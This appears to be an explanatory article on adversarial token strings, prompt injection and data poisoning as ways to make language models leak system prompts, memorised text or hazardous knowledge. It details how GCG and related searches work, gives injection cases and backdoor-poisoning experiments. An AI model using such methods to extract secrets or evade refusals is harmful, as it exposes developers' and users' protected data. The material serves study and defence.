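# Adversarial Token Sequences That Make Language Models Reveal Protected Information

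## What is an adversarial string, and what can it make a model reveal?

An adversarial string is text chosen to make a language model behave against its designers' intent. Many look like gibberish to a person. An adversarial string may make a chatbot repeat instructions its developer wanted hidden, recite passages from its training data, or answer a question it would otherwise refuse. Researchers described similar inputs for image classifiers in 2013 and 2014, and reliable ways of finding adversarial strings for chat models came in 2023.

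A harmless experiment called the numbers test isolates the effect. Geiping, Shu and colleagues (2024) ran it on Llama-2-7b-chat, a small chat model that Meta released in 2023, in *Coercing LLMs to Do and Reveal (Almost) Anything*. They picked a random 15-digit number and used an algorithm to search for text that would make the model write exactly that number. The model normally opens its replies with an agreement or a refusal, and its chance of producing the digits was 0%. Putting 256 meaningless chunks of ordinary keyboard text in the user's message raised that chance to 100%. The 70-billion-parameter version behaved the same way. Strings without any letters also worked every time.

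Anyone can get a chatbot to print a number by asking for it. *Claudini* (2026), a project in which AI agents wrote new attack algorithms, still uses random targets as a test, even though a string longer than its target can simply contain the target. One agent, GPT-5.5, found that shortcut within eight attempts, and the researchers left the result out of their main comparison. The numbers test also measures only control over the model's output, not leakage, because the attacker already knows the digits.

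Geiping and colleagues also forced Llama 2 to produce profanity, which its training discourages. This is arguably a harder test than random digits, which nobody trains a model to avoid. Strings of 8 or 16 chunks were enough, and several worked on every try.

### From text to tokens

Language models read and write text in chunks called tokens, each usually a word, a piece of a word or a symbol. A program called the tokeniser cuts text into tokens from a fixed list, the vocabulary. Llama 2's vocabulary has 32,000 entries. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives 201,088 for two models whose weights (the billions of learned numbers that determine what a model does) anyone can download. Developers commonly build the list by byte pair encoding, which starts from single bytes and repeatedly merges the pair that occurs most often in a sample of text. Common words end up as one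 token and rare words as several. If the sample differs from the text that later trains the model, the list can include entries that rarely appeared in the training text, known as glitch tokens.

Each token then becomes a list of numbers, its embedding. In the gpt-oss models that list is 2,880 numbers long. The model passes the embeddings through its layers and produces a probability for every entry in the vocabulary as the next token. Software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. For an input x and a reply made of tokens t₁, t₂, … tₙ, the probability of the whole reply is a product:

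p(reply | x) = p(t₁ | x) × p(t₂ | x, t₁) × … × p(tₙ | x, t₁ … tₙ₋₁)

Forcing an exact text is therefore hard. If each of fifteen tokens has a 90% chance of being produced, the full sequence has only about a 21% chance, so a string that works every time has to raise nearly every token's probability close to 1. Geiping and colleagues found that longer targets generally need longer strings, and that the string may have to grow faster than the target, although the randomness of the search makes the exact relationship hard to determine. The input x can be any sequence of tokens and does not have to read as language.

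### The chat template and the system prompt

After its first stage of training, a model only continues text. To turn it into a chat partner, developers wrap each message in a fixed layout called the chat template. The template relies on special tokens, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) defines as reserved vocabulary entries that carry structure instead of linguistic content. For example, they mark where a user's turn begins and ends. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists three traditional roles: user for the person's messages, assistant for the model's replies, and system for the system prompt. The system prompt contains the developer's instructions. It comes before the conversation, and the user usually can't see it.

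Developers also train models to rank these roles when instructions conflict. In the gpt-oss models, the order from highest to lowest priority is system, developer, user, assistant, tool. But the model receives all the text as one sequence of tokens, and it has only learned to follow the ranking. Nothing in the input enforces a separation between the developer's text and the user's.

### Safety training comes last

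A model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, the first stage, in which it learns to predict vast amounts of text. Developers usually teach it to refuse requests in the next stage, post-training. OpenAI used post-training to teach the gpt-oss models to refuse requests such as those for illicit advice, to resist jailbreaks (inputs that get around such refusals) and to respect the order of roles.

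That second stage seems to change a model only shallowly. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes a 2023 finding by Jain and colleagues that fine-tuning, meaning further training on a narrower set of examples, rarely changes a model's underlying capabilities. It adds a thin "wrapper" over them, and a little more training can bring the old capability back. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on models' internal workings, repeats this account for safety training. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) cites further findings that as few as ten adversarial training examples can undo a model's refusals and that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of a reply.

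That is a good deal of evidence for a shallow layer, though it doesn't cover every model. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a review of how researchers measure safety, lists shallow refusals as one of several recurring problems but doesn't claim that current methods uniformly fail. The wrapper picture does explain why a string might work, because if a model merely withholds something, an attacker only has to find an input that gets the model to reveal it.

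### Three kinds of protected information

Protected information here means anything a model can produce but is meant to withhold. There are three kinds, each found in a different place.

An adversarial string can make a model reveal text in its context window. The context window is all the text the model is given when it writes a response, including the system prompt, any documents the software has fetched, and earlier messages. To leak this text, the model only has to copy it. Geiping and colleagues found strings that made Llama 2 repeat system prompts that had not been used in the search for those strings.

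Models memorise some of their training text and can reproduce it. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) describes the standard test, which gives the model the first 50 tokens of a 100-token passage from known training text and counts a success if it writes the other 50 exactly. Extraction doesn't always require a gibberish string. Earlier researchers recovered entire copyrighted books, nearly word for word, from Llama 3.1 70B by giving it a short piece of the real text and letting it continue.

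**Hazardous knowledge.** *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) deals with dual-use knowledge, which serves legitimate science but could also help someone do harm. Any specific, correct answer counts as a leak, since there is no single hidden passage to recover.

An attack on one kind of protected information may not work on another, because each requires the model to do something different. A string that gets past a refusal can't make a model recite a passage it never memorised. Making a model copy its system prompt doesn't help an attacker who wants an answer to a dangerous question, since the answer isn't in the prompt.

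Filtering training data can keep knowledge out of a model, but it doesn't protect information in the model's context. O'Brien and colleagues trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on data from which they had removed text related to biological threats. The models still lacked most of that knowledge after attackers fine-tuned them for up to 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens of such text, so an adversarial string could extract little of it. However, the same models could use the dangerous information when someone placed it in their context, for example through a search tool. Filtering also can't protect a system prompt, which a developer may write long after training ends.

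### What the attacker can see

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, separate three levels of access.

- **White-box access:** the attacker has the model's weights, can watch its internal states and can compute gradients, which measure how a small change in the input would change the output.
- **Black-box access with probabilities:** the attacker can send any input and sees the scores the model gives to possible next tokens, but not the weights.
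- **Text-only access:** the attacker sees nothing except the finished reply.

The numbers test used white-box access, which anyone has to a model with downloadable weights. The public normally has text-only access to commercial chatbots. An attacker's access level limits how they can search for a string, but anyone who can send a model a message can try a string that somebody else has found. This is why it matters so much whether a string found on an open model also works on a closed one.

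### Attack success rate

Researchers usually report results as an attack success rate. It sounds like the share of attacks that succeed. In practice, as Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out, it is usually the share of *goals* that an attacker reaches, and a goal often counts as reached if any one of many tries works. If each try succeeds with probability p, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in K tries is

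1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

With p at 1%, that comes to about 60% after 90 tries and 98% after 392.

The second figure comes from a real comparison, in which an earlier study reported 89% success for a method that varied a model's output settings and 31% for Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), the standard search for gibberish strings. But the first method got 392 replies per request, while GCG got one. Chouldechova and colleagues then sent plain harmful requests to Llama 2 7B without any attack, sampled 50 replies to each at a setting that makes output very random, and reached 83%. The best of 17 published jailbreaks in a large comparison had scored 88% on that model, with a similar but not identical judge.

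The judge is the other half of the number. A match with a known text is easy to check, so the numbers test and the extraction of memorised passages need little judgement. A jailbreak needs someone or something to decide whether the reply was harmful. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, put 50 harmful requests to three small models and scored the replies in three ways. One method looked only for the absence of stock refusal phrases, another used a trained classifier, and the third had a language model rate how specific and convincing the answer was. For GCG suffixes (strings added to the end of a request) the results were:

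| Model | No refusal phrase | Trained classifier | Language model as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 34% | 4% | 18% |
| Vicuna 7B | 90% | 36% | 34% |
| Qwen3 8B | 74% | 24% | 28% |

By the same judge, Vicuna gave harmful answers to 24% of the requests with no attack and 34% with the suffix, so the suffix added only ten percentage points. The two scoring methods differed most on another attack, which translated requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. Its success rate was 96.0% when scored by refusal phrases and 2.7% when scored by the language-model judge. When the researchers read 50 of Vicuna's replies, they found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

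This kind of error may be especially common with gibberish strings. Chouldechova and colleagues suspect that these strings produce more confused replies, which a judge can mistake for compliance. Geiping and colleagues found a similar problem when they searched for strings that made a list of refusal phrases unlikely, and Llama 2 still refused, but in mock-Shakespearean English.

The failures are still real. Llama 2 refused all 50 of Nguyen and colleagues' requests when asked once. When they sent each request 100 times, unaltered, the language-model judge found at least one harmful answer for half of the requests, and an informal reading by hand put the figure at about 42%. A single refusal is therefore weak evidence of safety, at least for a small model of that age.

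A success rate therefore means little unless the test conditions are reported with it. *EvalSafetyGap* recommends reporting six: what counts as harmful, what access the attacker had, how many tries they had, who judged the results, how much the defence worsens the model for ordinary users, and which model version and settings were tested. Studies also define the rate itself differently. Geiping and colleagues measure the share of the target text that appears in each reply, averaged over 50 replies, so 90% can mean that most of a secret came out each time, whereas in another study it would mean that nine in ten attempts succeeded.

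### Why a weakness belongs to a particular model

An attack that persuades or deceives a model works through meaning, and a person can usually see its purpose. But a gibberish string may work through details of one model that no reader could guess.

Models have different vocabularies, so another model's tokeniser may split the same string into different tokens and give that model a different input. Special tokens also vary. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) notes that model families mark the same role with entirely different token sequences, and *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) reports that the template for Google's Gemma-2-9B-it has no system role. Some of the strings found for Llama 2 contain fragments that resemble its own role markers. For a model with different markers, those fragments are ordinary text.

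The model's weights also matter because a white-box search tunes the string to them token by token. Training matters too because it determines how often the model was exposed to each token and which requests it learned to refuse.

Geiping and colleagues found some meaningful text in many of their strings, such as scraps of computer code and words describing the task. They saw no evidence that the strings need this text to work. The numbers test supports that, because it succeeded with only punctuation and symbols.

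## How does this differ from prompt injection and data poisoning?

A chatbot might reveal a password because someone sent it an adversarial string, because it followed an instruction it should have ignored (prompt injection), or because someone tampered with its training data (data poisoning). The reply can look the same in all three cases.

| | Adversarial string | Prompt injection | Data poisoning |
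|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker controls | The input | The input, or a document the model reads | Part of the training data |
| When the attacker acts | After training | After training | Before or during training |
| What fails | A quirk of the tokeniser or weights | The ranking of instructions | The integrity of training |
| What removes the weakness | New weights or a new tokeniser can stop a known string, but not every string | Better training in which instructions to follow reduces it, and limits on what the model can see and do reduce the harm | Retraining without the poisoned data |

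A known string often stops working when a developer updates the model, because the search tuned it to the old weights, but the underlying weakness is harder to remove. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) cites a theoretical result in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that as long as a model has any chance of behaving in an unwanted way, some prompt exists that will trigger the behaviour.

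### Prompt injection

In prompt injection, a model follows instructions from an untrusted source instead of doing its assigned task. The injected task doesn't have to be harmful. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini, 2026) gives the example of an application whose system prompt tells the model to summarise a book. If a user asks for a cheesecake recipe and the model writes one instead of the summary, the injection has succeeded.

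A prompt injection is direct if the attacker types the instructions to the model, and indirect if the attacker puts them in something the model will read later, such as a web page, an email or a file. In a 2025 case that Serpa and colleagues list, a developer asks an AI assistant to check the open issues (bug reports and requests) for a project on GitHub, a site for sharing code. One issue contains hostile instructions that lead the assistant to publish data from the developer's private projects. In a direct attack the user is the attacker, but NIST points out that the user is often the victim of an indirect one.

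Both kinds work because nothing in a model's input enforces a separation between instructions and data. NIST compares this to SQL injection, an attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by passing the user's text to the database separately from the command.

With language models, developers rely instead on a ranking of roles that the model learns, known as the instruction hierarchy. Text from tools and documents usually ranks last. Wallace and colleagues formally described this idea in 2024. They observed that models often gave a developer's system prompt the same priority as text from strangers, and found that training on examples of conflicting instructions made models more robust.

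The ranking can still fail on inputs unlike those in training. Serpa and colleagues cite 2026 work by Ye and colleagues that traces injection to role confusion, in which a model infers where text came from by how it sounds rather than by its label. The model may therefore treat a sentence in a web page as if it came from the developer because it reads like a developer's instruction.

A developer can also write the ranking into the system prompt, but this relies on the same model to enforce it. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) tested this on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with its built-in safety filters switched off. They put three secrets in the system prompt, along with a statement that its instructions had top priority and could not change. An AI attacker sent ten messages a round, adapting them to the replies, and obtained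 a critical leak in round 247. When the system prompt only contained rules against revealing credentials, the attacker needed 49 rounds. The paper reports one long campaign for each of these defences, so chance may explain some of the gap. Several of the researchers work for Swept AI, an AI security company.

### Why plain language can work on many models

Chat models have all learned to follow written instructions, so an injection in plain language may work on models from different companies. An optimised string may depend on one model's tokeniser and weights, so there is less reason to expect it to work on other models, although some do transfer.

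The best evidence would come from sending the same plain text to many models. NIST describes a similar experiment in which a small, fixed set of requests extracted more than 60% of system prompts for some pairs of model and dataset. Serpa and colleagues tested far more models, 363 in total, but adapted the attack to each one. They placed a random 16-character code in the system prompts and obtained it from 296 models. An AI agent, guided by a human researcher, wrote the messages, which ranged from simple requests to translations and other disguises. The result shows that the weakness is widespread, but not that any single message works on every model.

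Deep and colleagues' comparison of three companies' models has the same limit, because each model faced attacks that another copy of itself had written and refined. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 all revealed every planted secret with their default safety settings on.

### Data poisoning

A data poisoner changes what a model learns, often to plant a backdoor. A model with a backdoor behaves normally until its input contains a particular trigger, such as an unusual phrase. Ordinary tests can easily miss the backdoor because the testers don't know the trigger.

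Developers collect much of their training data from the public web, where an attacker can publish or edit text. Some datasets are only lists of web addresses, and NIST notes that an attacker may be able to buy some of the listed domains and replace their content.

Earlier research on pretraining poisoning assumed that an attacker would control a fixed percentage of the data, for example 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that would be 260 million tokens, or roughly 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025) found that 250 such documents were enough.

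The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They trained each size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random into the training data and repeated every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

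Each poisoned document started with a piece of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then several hundred random tokens. The intended lesson was that nonsense follows the trigger. To check whether a model had learned it, the researchers compared its output with and without the trigger using perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is per token:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × [log p(t₁) + log p(t₂) + … + log p(tₙ)])

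A perplexity of 50 is equivalent to choosing evenly among 50 tokens at each step. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, the point at which the text became noticeably worse. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed. The effect of the 250 documents was about the same across model sizes, even though they made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest.

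The pattern also held for other behaviours. Souly and colleagues took a half-trained model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples the model had seen, even when their share of the data varied from 0.1% to 5%. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small chat model from Meta, to answer harmful requests only when a trigger followed them. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. This experiment is the closest to a leak of protected information, because the trigger made the model give answers it would otherwise withhold.

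These results don't demonstrate a complete attack on a commercial chatbot. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether a backdoor from pretraining survives the safety training that follows, and they describe earlier findings on that question as inconclusive. More training on clean text slowly weakened the German backdoor, and the rate depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned documents. They also put those documents directly into the training set, so the experiments don't measure how many would get past a developer's filters.

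Souly and colleagues argue that poisoning gets easier as models grow, because a larger dataset gives an attacker more places to plant documents while the number needed stays nearly constant. That is plausible, but it depends on the number staying constant well beyond 13 billion parameters and on filters not improving as datasets grow.

### A planted trigger and a found string

A backdoor trigger and an adversarial string may both look like meaningless text. But a poisoner picks the trigger first, and the model then learns to respond to it. An attacker looking for an adversarial string starts with an existing model and searches for whatever happens to work, even though nobody intended the model to respond to that string.

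A poisoner can therefore choose a trigger that is short and easy to remember, and doesn't need access to the model's weights. The same kind of document can also compromise several models, as it did at all four model sizes in Souly and colleagues' main experiment. A planted trigger can be quite exact, since similar-looking phrases generally didn't cause the switch in the German experiment.

It may be impossible to tell from the model alone whether an adversarial sequence exploits a planted backdoor or a feature learned from ordinary data. NIST cites work by Khaddaj and colleagues showing that, without further assumptions about the attack, a backdoor is indistinguishable from a feature that occurs naturally in the data. A defender who assumes that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the data can look for the training examples that produce it and remove them.

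Defenders can also try to recover a trigger with the same kind of search that attackers use. NIST describes NeuralCleanse as the first such method. It uses optimisation to find the pattern that most reliably makes a classifier give wrong answers. Later methods are faster and can handle several triggers. But NIST warns that researchers designed most backdoor defences for image classifiers with fixed trigger patterns, and that triggers based on meaning would be harder to reconstruct.

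Planted triggers are harder to find in language models than in classifiers. Llama 2's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 33 trillion possible three-token triggers. A classifier has a fixed list of outputs to check, but a language model can write anything, so the defender may not know what behaviour to search for. The search may also find a string that makes the model misbehave even though nobody planted it, so proof of poisoning has to come from the training data. NIST describes a technique called poison forensics, which traces an attack on a deployed model back to the responsible training examples.

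### Where the categories overlap

An attacker can put an optimised string in a web page for a model to read. The string then reaches the model by indirect prompt injection, though it may work through a quirk of the model's weights. NIST cites Neural Exec as an example, a method that searches for text that makes a model carry out instructions an attacker has placed in a document. Such text can survive the software that splits and filters documents before the model sees them. The *Claudini* project tested optimised injections against Meta-SecAlign, a model trained to resist injection.

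Search can also help a poisoner. Souly and colleagues cite work by Bouaziz and colleagues, who used gradients to craft training text that taught a model a response to a particular prompt. The prompt itself never appeared in the training data, so a defender could not find the poisoned text by filtering for that prompt.

Some triggers have no attacker behind them at all. Gaps in the training data can create them by accident, as with glitch tokens.

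### How NIST and OWASP draw the lines

NIST sorts attacks by what the attacker wants and what they can control. An attacker who can only send messages has query access, one who can change documents the model will read has resource control, and one who can alter training examples has training data control. NIST classifies all attacks a user makes by sending messages as "direct prompting attacks", including jailbreaks and direct prompt injection. Searching for gibberish strings is one technique for such attacks, alongside role-play and disguised wording, and NIST says attackers can use it for indirect injection too.

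The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) publishes a ranked list of security risks for application developers. OWASP (2024) defines prompt injection much more broadly, as any case in which a prompt changes a model's behaviour or output in unintended ways. That includes jailbreaks, adversarial suffixes and text that people can't read, as well as accidents. In one of OWASP's examples, a company hides an instruction in a job advert to catch applications written by AI, and an applicant unknowingly triggers it by using a chatbot to improve a CV. OWASP's 2023 description was narrower and, according to SC Media, tied prompt injection closely to jailbreaks.

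The broad definition suits a developer who has to protect an application against all of these inputs, but it is less useful for finding a cause. A gibberish suffix may contain no instruction, in which case improving how the model ranks instructions wouldn't necessarily stop it. The same is true of some ordinary English. Serpa and colleagues illustrate prompt injection with an experiment in which a random sentence about cats made some models get maths problems wrong. The sentence contained no instruction, so under the narrower definition it is a readable adversarial string.

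NIST and OWASP also differ over retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a collection of documents and puts the results in the model's context. NIST classifies an attack on that collection as indirect prompt injection, though it calls the technique "knowledge base poisoning". OWASP's *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning* classifies tampering with embedding data, the numerical form in which such systems store text for searching, as data poisoning. But OWASP's entry on prompt injection also covers altering a document in such a collection. Under the definitions above, a document with hidden instructions is an injection because it doesn't change the model's training. A document that only contains a false fact fits neither category well.

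OWASP (2026) released a new edition of its LLM Top 10 in August 2026. Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* still ranks prompt injection first and lists data and model poisoning separately, in fifth place. "Hidden context exposure" replaces the 2025 edition's "system prompt leakage".

### Working out why a chatbot leaked a password

Suppose a shop's customer-service chatbot prints a staff password from its system prompt, and any of three things could be the cause. The customer's question about returns ended in a line of odd characters. Before answering, the chatbot had fetched a page from the shop's public forum that contained a sentence addressed to AI assistants. The shop had also fine-tuned the model on old customer chats supplied by a contractor.

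The shop's engineers should first recreate the incident in a separate copy of the system, with a fake password and the same tokens, model version and settings. They should run it many times, say 100, because the chatbot's output is partly random. They should also test a plain question about returns, without the odd characters or the forum page. If that question leaks the password just as often, the chatbot is simply bad at protecting it, and the engineers don't need any of the three explanations.

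If the suspicious text does matter, they can change one thing at a time. In a simple case, with the odd characters as either the adversarial string or the planted trigger, they would expect these results:

| Test | Adversarial string | Prompt injection from the page | Planted trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the forum page | Still leaks | Stops | Still leaks |
| Paraphrase the suspicious text | Usually stops | Usually still leaks | Usually stops |
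| Replay on an unrelated model | Usually no leak | Often leaks | No leak, unless it learned from the same data |
| Retrain without the suspicious chats | May stop | Usually still leaks | Stops |

Paraphrasing the input distinguishes an injection from the other two causes, because an instruction keeps its meaning when reworded. It can't distinguish an optimised string from a planted trigger, since both may depend on exact text. Replaying the incident on an unrelated model can't distinguish them either. Even a test on the original model, from before the shop's fine-tuning, isn't conclusive. If the odd characters have no effect on it, the chats may have planted a trigger, or an attacker may have tuned a string to the fine-tuned weights.

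The engineers can search the contractor's chats for the odd characters. Finding them next to replies that reveal system prompts would be strong evidence of poisoning. To confirm it, the engineers could retrain two copies of the model from the same starting point, one without the suspicious chats and one without an equal number of chats chosen at random. The second copy is needed because any retraining changes the weights, which might also break an optimised string. If the leak stops only in the copy trained without the suspicious chats, those chats caused it, whether or not the contractor meant them to. If it stops in both copies, an optimised string is more likely.

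The results may also be mixed. Suppose the odd characters had been on the forum page instead of in the customer's message. If removing the page and rewording the characters each stop the leak, and an unrelated model keeps the password secret, the most likely explanation is an optimised string that reached the chatbot by indirect injection.

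## How does an algorithm search for a string that works?

Most searches start from a target, the text the attacker wants the model to write. The target was a 15-digit number in the numbers test, and in a jailbreak it is usually the opening of an answer the model would otherwise refuse to give. The algorithm then looks for L tokens from the vocabulary V that make the target as likely as possible.

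It measures progress with the token-forcing loss, the negative log-probability of the target. For an input x that contains the adversarial string, and a target made of tokens t₁ … tₙ, the loss is

loss(x) = −log p(t₁ | x) − log p(t₂ | x, t₁) − … − log p(tₙ | x, t₁ … tₙ₋₁)

Suppose a target has three tokens, and the model currently gives them probabilities of 0.01, 0.5 and 0.9. With natural logarithms, the loss is 4.605 + 0.693 + 0.105, or about 5.40. Most of this comes from the first token, so raising its probability could reduce the loss most. A better string raises the three probabilities to 0.6, 0.9 and 0.95, which reduces the loss to 0.67. The chance of getting the whole target rises from 0.45% to 51%.

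Nobody can find the best string by trying every possible string. With 32,000 tokens and 20 positions, there are about 10⁹⁰ of them. Testing a trillion per second would take about 10⁷⁸ seconds, and the universe is less than 10¹⁸ seconds old.

Searching for an adversarial string is harder than searching for an adversarial image, because tokens have no intermediate values. An image attacker can darken a pixel very slightly, check the gradient and repeat, but a text attacker has to replace one whole token with another. The standard algorithms use the gradient to estimate which replacements are worth trying.

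### From HotFlip to GCG

Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, found a way to make that guess with little computation. They attacked a classifier that read news stories one character at a time and sorted them into four topics. Testing every possible character change would require running the classifier once per change. HotFlip instead estimates the effects of all the changes from one forward pass, which runs the model, and one backward pass, which computes the gradients. It fooled the classifier on more than 90% of stories, even when success required the classifier to have 90% confidence in the wrong topic. When success required 50% confidence, HotFlip changed only 4.18% of the characters on average.

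HotFlip needed a new search for every story. *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (Wallace, Feng and colleagues, 2019) describes a search for a single sequence that would work on any text in a dataset. The search averaged the gradient over a batch of examples, so a token scored well only if it helped across the batch. Adding three words to the front of positive film reviews cut one classifier's accuracy on them from 86.2% to 29.1%. Another sequence made GPT-2, an early text generator from OpenAI, write racist text after harmless inputs.

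Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020) developed *AutoPrompt* to find out what language models know, not to attack them. They suspected that badly worded questions failed to bring out some of that knowledge. Their algorithm takes one position in the prompt, uses the gradient to shortlist the most promising tokens, runs the model on each and keeps the best. The prompts it found looked like nonsense, but with one of them the model RoBERTa classified film reviews with 91.4% accuracy, compared with 85.2% for a prompt written by hand.

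These methods didn't carry over easily to chat models, and some researchers reported that automatic searches couldn't break them reliably. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, got much better results with a small change to AutoPrompt. AutoPrompt spends all the tests in a step on one position, while their algorithm, GCG, spreads the same number of tests over every position in the string. They gave both algorithms 20 tokens to optimise, 500 steps and 512 tests per step:

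| Test | Model | AutoPrompt | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force an exact harmful text | Vicuna 7B | 25% | 88% |
| Force an exact harmful text | Llama 2 7B | 3% | 57% |
| Separate suffix for each request | Vicuna 7B | 95% | 99% |
| Separate suffix for each request | Llama 2 7B | 45% | 56% |
| One suffix, tried on 100 new requests | Vicuna 7B | 98% | 98% |
| One suffix, tried on 100 new requests | Llama 2 7B | 35% | 84% |

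The exact-text results are the best evidence that GCG is a better search method, because they don't depend on a judge. The texts averaged 16 tokens, and two other earlier methods never elicited one. In the remaining tests, a reply counted as a success if it made a reasonable attempt at the request. AutoPrompt did almost as well as GCG in those tests on Vicuna, which shows how little the algorithm matters on a weak model.

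### One step of GCG

GCG represents the choice of token at each position as a one-hot vector, a row of 32,000 numbers with a 1 for the chosen token and 0 for every other. Multiplying this row by the table of embeddings gives the chosen token's embedding. The algorithm can therefore compute a gradient for every entry in the row, including tokens that aren't in the string. With the settings above, one step goes like this:

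1. Run the model on the current string and compute the gradient of the loss for every one-hot entry. With 20 positions, that gives 640,000 predictions.
2. At each position, keep the 256 tokens with the best predictions. This leaves 5,120 possible swaps.
3. Pick 512 of the swaps at random. Each one changes a single token.
4. Run the model on all 512 new strings and calculate the real loss of each.
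5. Keep the string with the lowest loss and start again from there.

The winner can be worse than the string it replaces, because step 5 only compares the new strings with each other. An attacker can save the best string from the whole run.

The original GCG algorithm is also prone to looping when it optimises very short strings. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) reports this problem with strings of two to five tokens, in a search for replies that get extreme scores from a reward model, a model that rates replies during training. Modifications from a later version, Faster-GCG, were especially important at these lengths.

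### Why GCG has to check its predictions

The prediction for a swap is the gradient multiplied by the difference between the two embeddings:

predicted change in loss = gradient · (new embedding − current embedding)

Real embeddings have thousands of numbers, but two are enough for an example. Say the current token is at (1, 0) and the gradient there is (0.5, −1). Token A is at (0, 1) and token B is at (2, 1).

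- **A:** the difference is (−1, 1), so the predicted change is (0.5 × −1) + (−1 × 1) = −1.5.
- **B:** the difference is (1, 1), so the predicted change is (0.5 × 1) + (−1 × 1) = −0.5.

The gradient only describes the slope at the current token, and the slope may change before the jump ends, so A may be the worse swap even though it looks better. Suppose the real loss also has a curved part, equal to half the square of the difference between the two coordinates' changes. For A, the changes are −1 and 1, which differ by 2, so the curved part adds 2 and the loss rises by 0.5. For B, both coordinates change by 1, so the curved part adds nothing and the loss falls by 0.5, as predicted.

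GCG would detect this in step 4. The random choice in step 3 also helps, because it can select tokens like B even when other tokens have better predictions.

Those checks account for most of the computation. A run of 500 steps with 512 candidates each takes 256,000 evaluations, less than half of the roughly 640,000 needed to check every single-token swap exactly in one step. In *TAO-Attack*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) timed an improved version of GCG at 5.7 seconds per step on one data-centre GPU, with a batch size of 256. At that speed, 500 steps take about 48 minutes.

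### Strings that change when written out

GCG chooses tokens, but a person using a chatbot sends text, which the chatbot's tokeniser may split into different tokens. For example, a search might put the token "in" before the token "put", but the tokeniser may turn the resulting text, "input", into one token. The model then gets a different token sequence from the one that the search tested, and the attack may fail.

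GCG software commonly converts each candidate to text and back to tokens, and discards those that change. This filter slightly reduces the number of strings to choose from. Someone who runs an open model on their own computer doesn't need it, because they can feed the tokens in directly. A success rate measured that way may overstate how often the attack would work for someone who has to type into a chat window.

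### Targets that only begin an answer

An attacker who asks a dangerous question can't use the answer as the target, because they don't have it. Even if they did, the model might be much more likely to word it differently. Zou and colleagues instead targeted an opening in which the model agrees to the request and repeats it, starting with words like "Sure, here is". They expected a model that began this way to go on to answer the question.

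Repeating the question in the target matters because, if the target were just "Sure", the search might find a string that tells the model to forget the question and tell a joke. The loss would be low because the model would say "Sure", but the attacker wouldn't get the protected information.

Even the longer opening doesn't guarantee an answer. *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (Geisler, Wollschläger et al., 2025) describes a suffix that made the target opening more than 60% likely on Gemma 1.1 7B, a small Google model, but the model completed the reply harmlessly. A lower loss therefore doesn't always mean a stronger attack, and a model can look safer than it is because the search optimized the wrong objective.

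Geisler and colleagues replaced the fixed target with a score for the whole reply. A judge model rates how harmful each reply is, and the search tries to maximise the average rating, weighted by how likely each reply is:

expected score = sum over all replies of p(reply | x) × score(reply)

There are far too many possible replies to add up, so the algorithm uses up to four at a time: a prepared opening, a random reply, the model's most likely reply and, once there is one, the most likely harmful reply found so far. Leaving aside a small correction, each reply's weight is its score minus the average score of the others. If a harmful reply scores 1 and the other three score 0, the harmful reply gets a weight of 1 and the others get −⅓ each. The search then makes the harmful reply more likely and the others less likely.

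With this change, GCG's success rate roughly doubled on Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. It rose from 2% to 50% on a version of Llama 3 with circuit breakers, a defence that disrupts the model's internal processing when it starts to produce something harmful. The size of the gain suggests that searches using the old target missed real weaknesses. But the new search depends on its judge, so it may also find strings that exploit the judge's mistakes.

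### One string for many requests

A string that works on one request may fail on the next. To find a universal string, the attacker adds up the losses for several requests and searches for a string s that lowers the total:

total loss(s) = loss₁(s) + loss₂(s) + … + lossₘ(s)

Each request has its own target. Zou and colleagues limited the size of each request's gradient so that no single request could dominate the choice of tokens. They also started with one request and added another whenever the suffix worked on all the current ones, which gave better results than using all 25 from the start. Using more requests requires more computing, and with all 25 in use, 500 steps would take 6.4 million evaluations.

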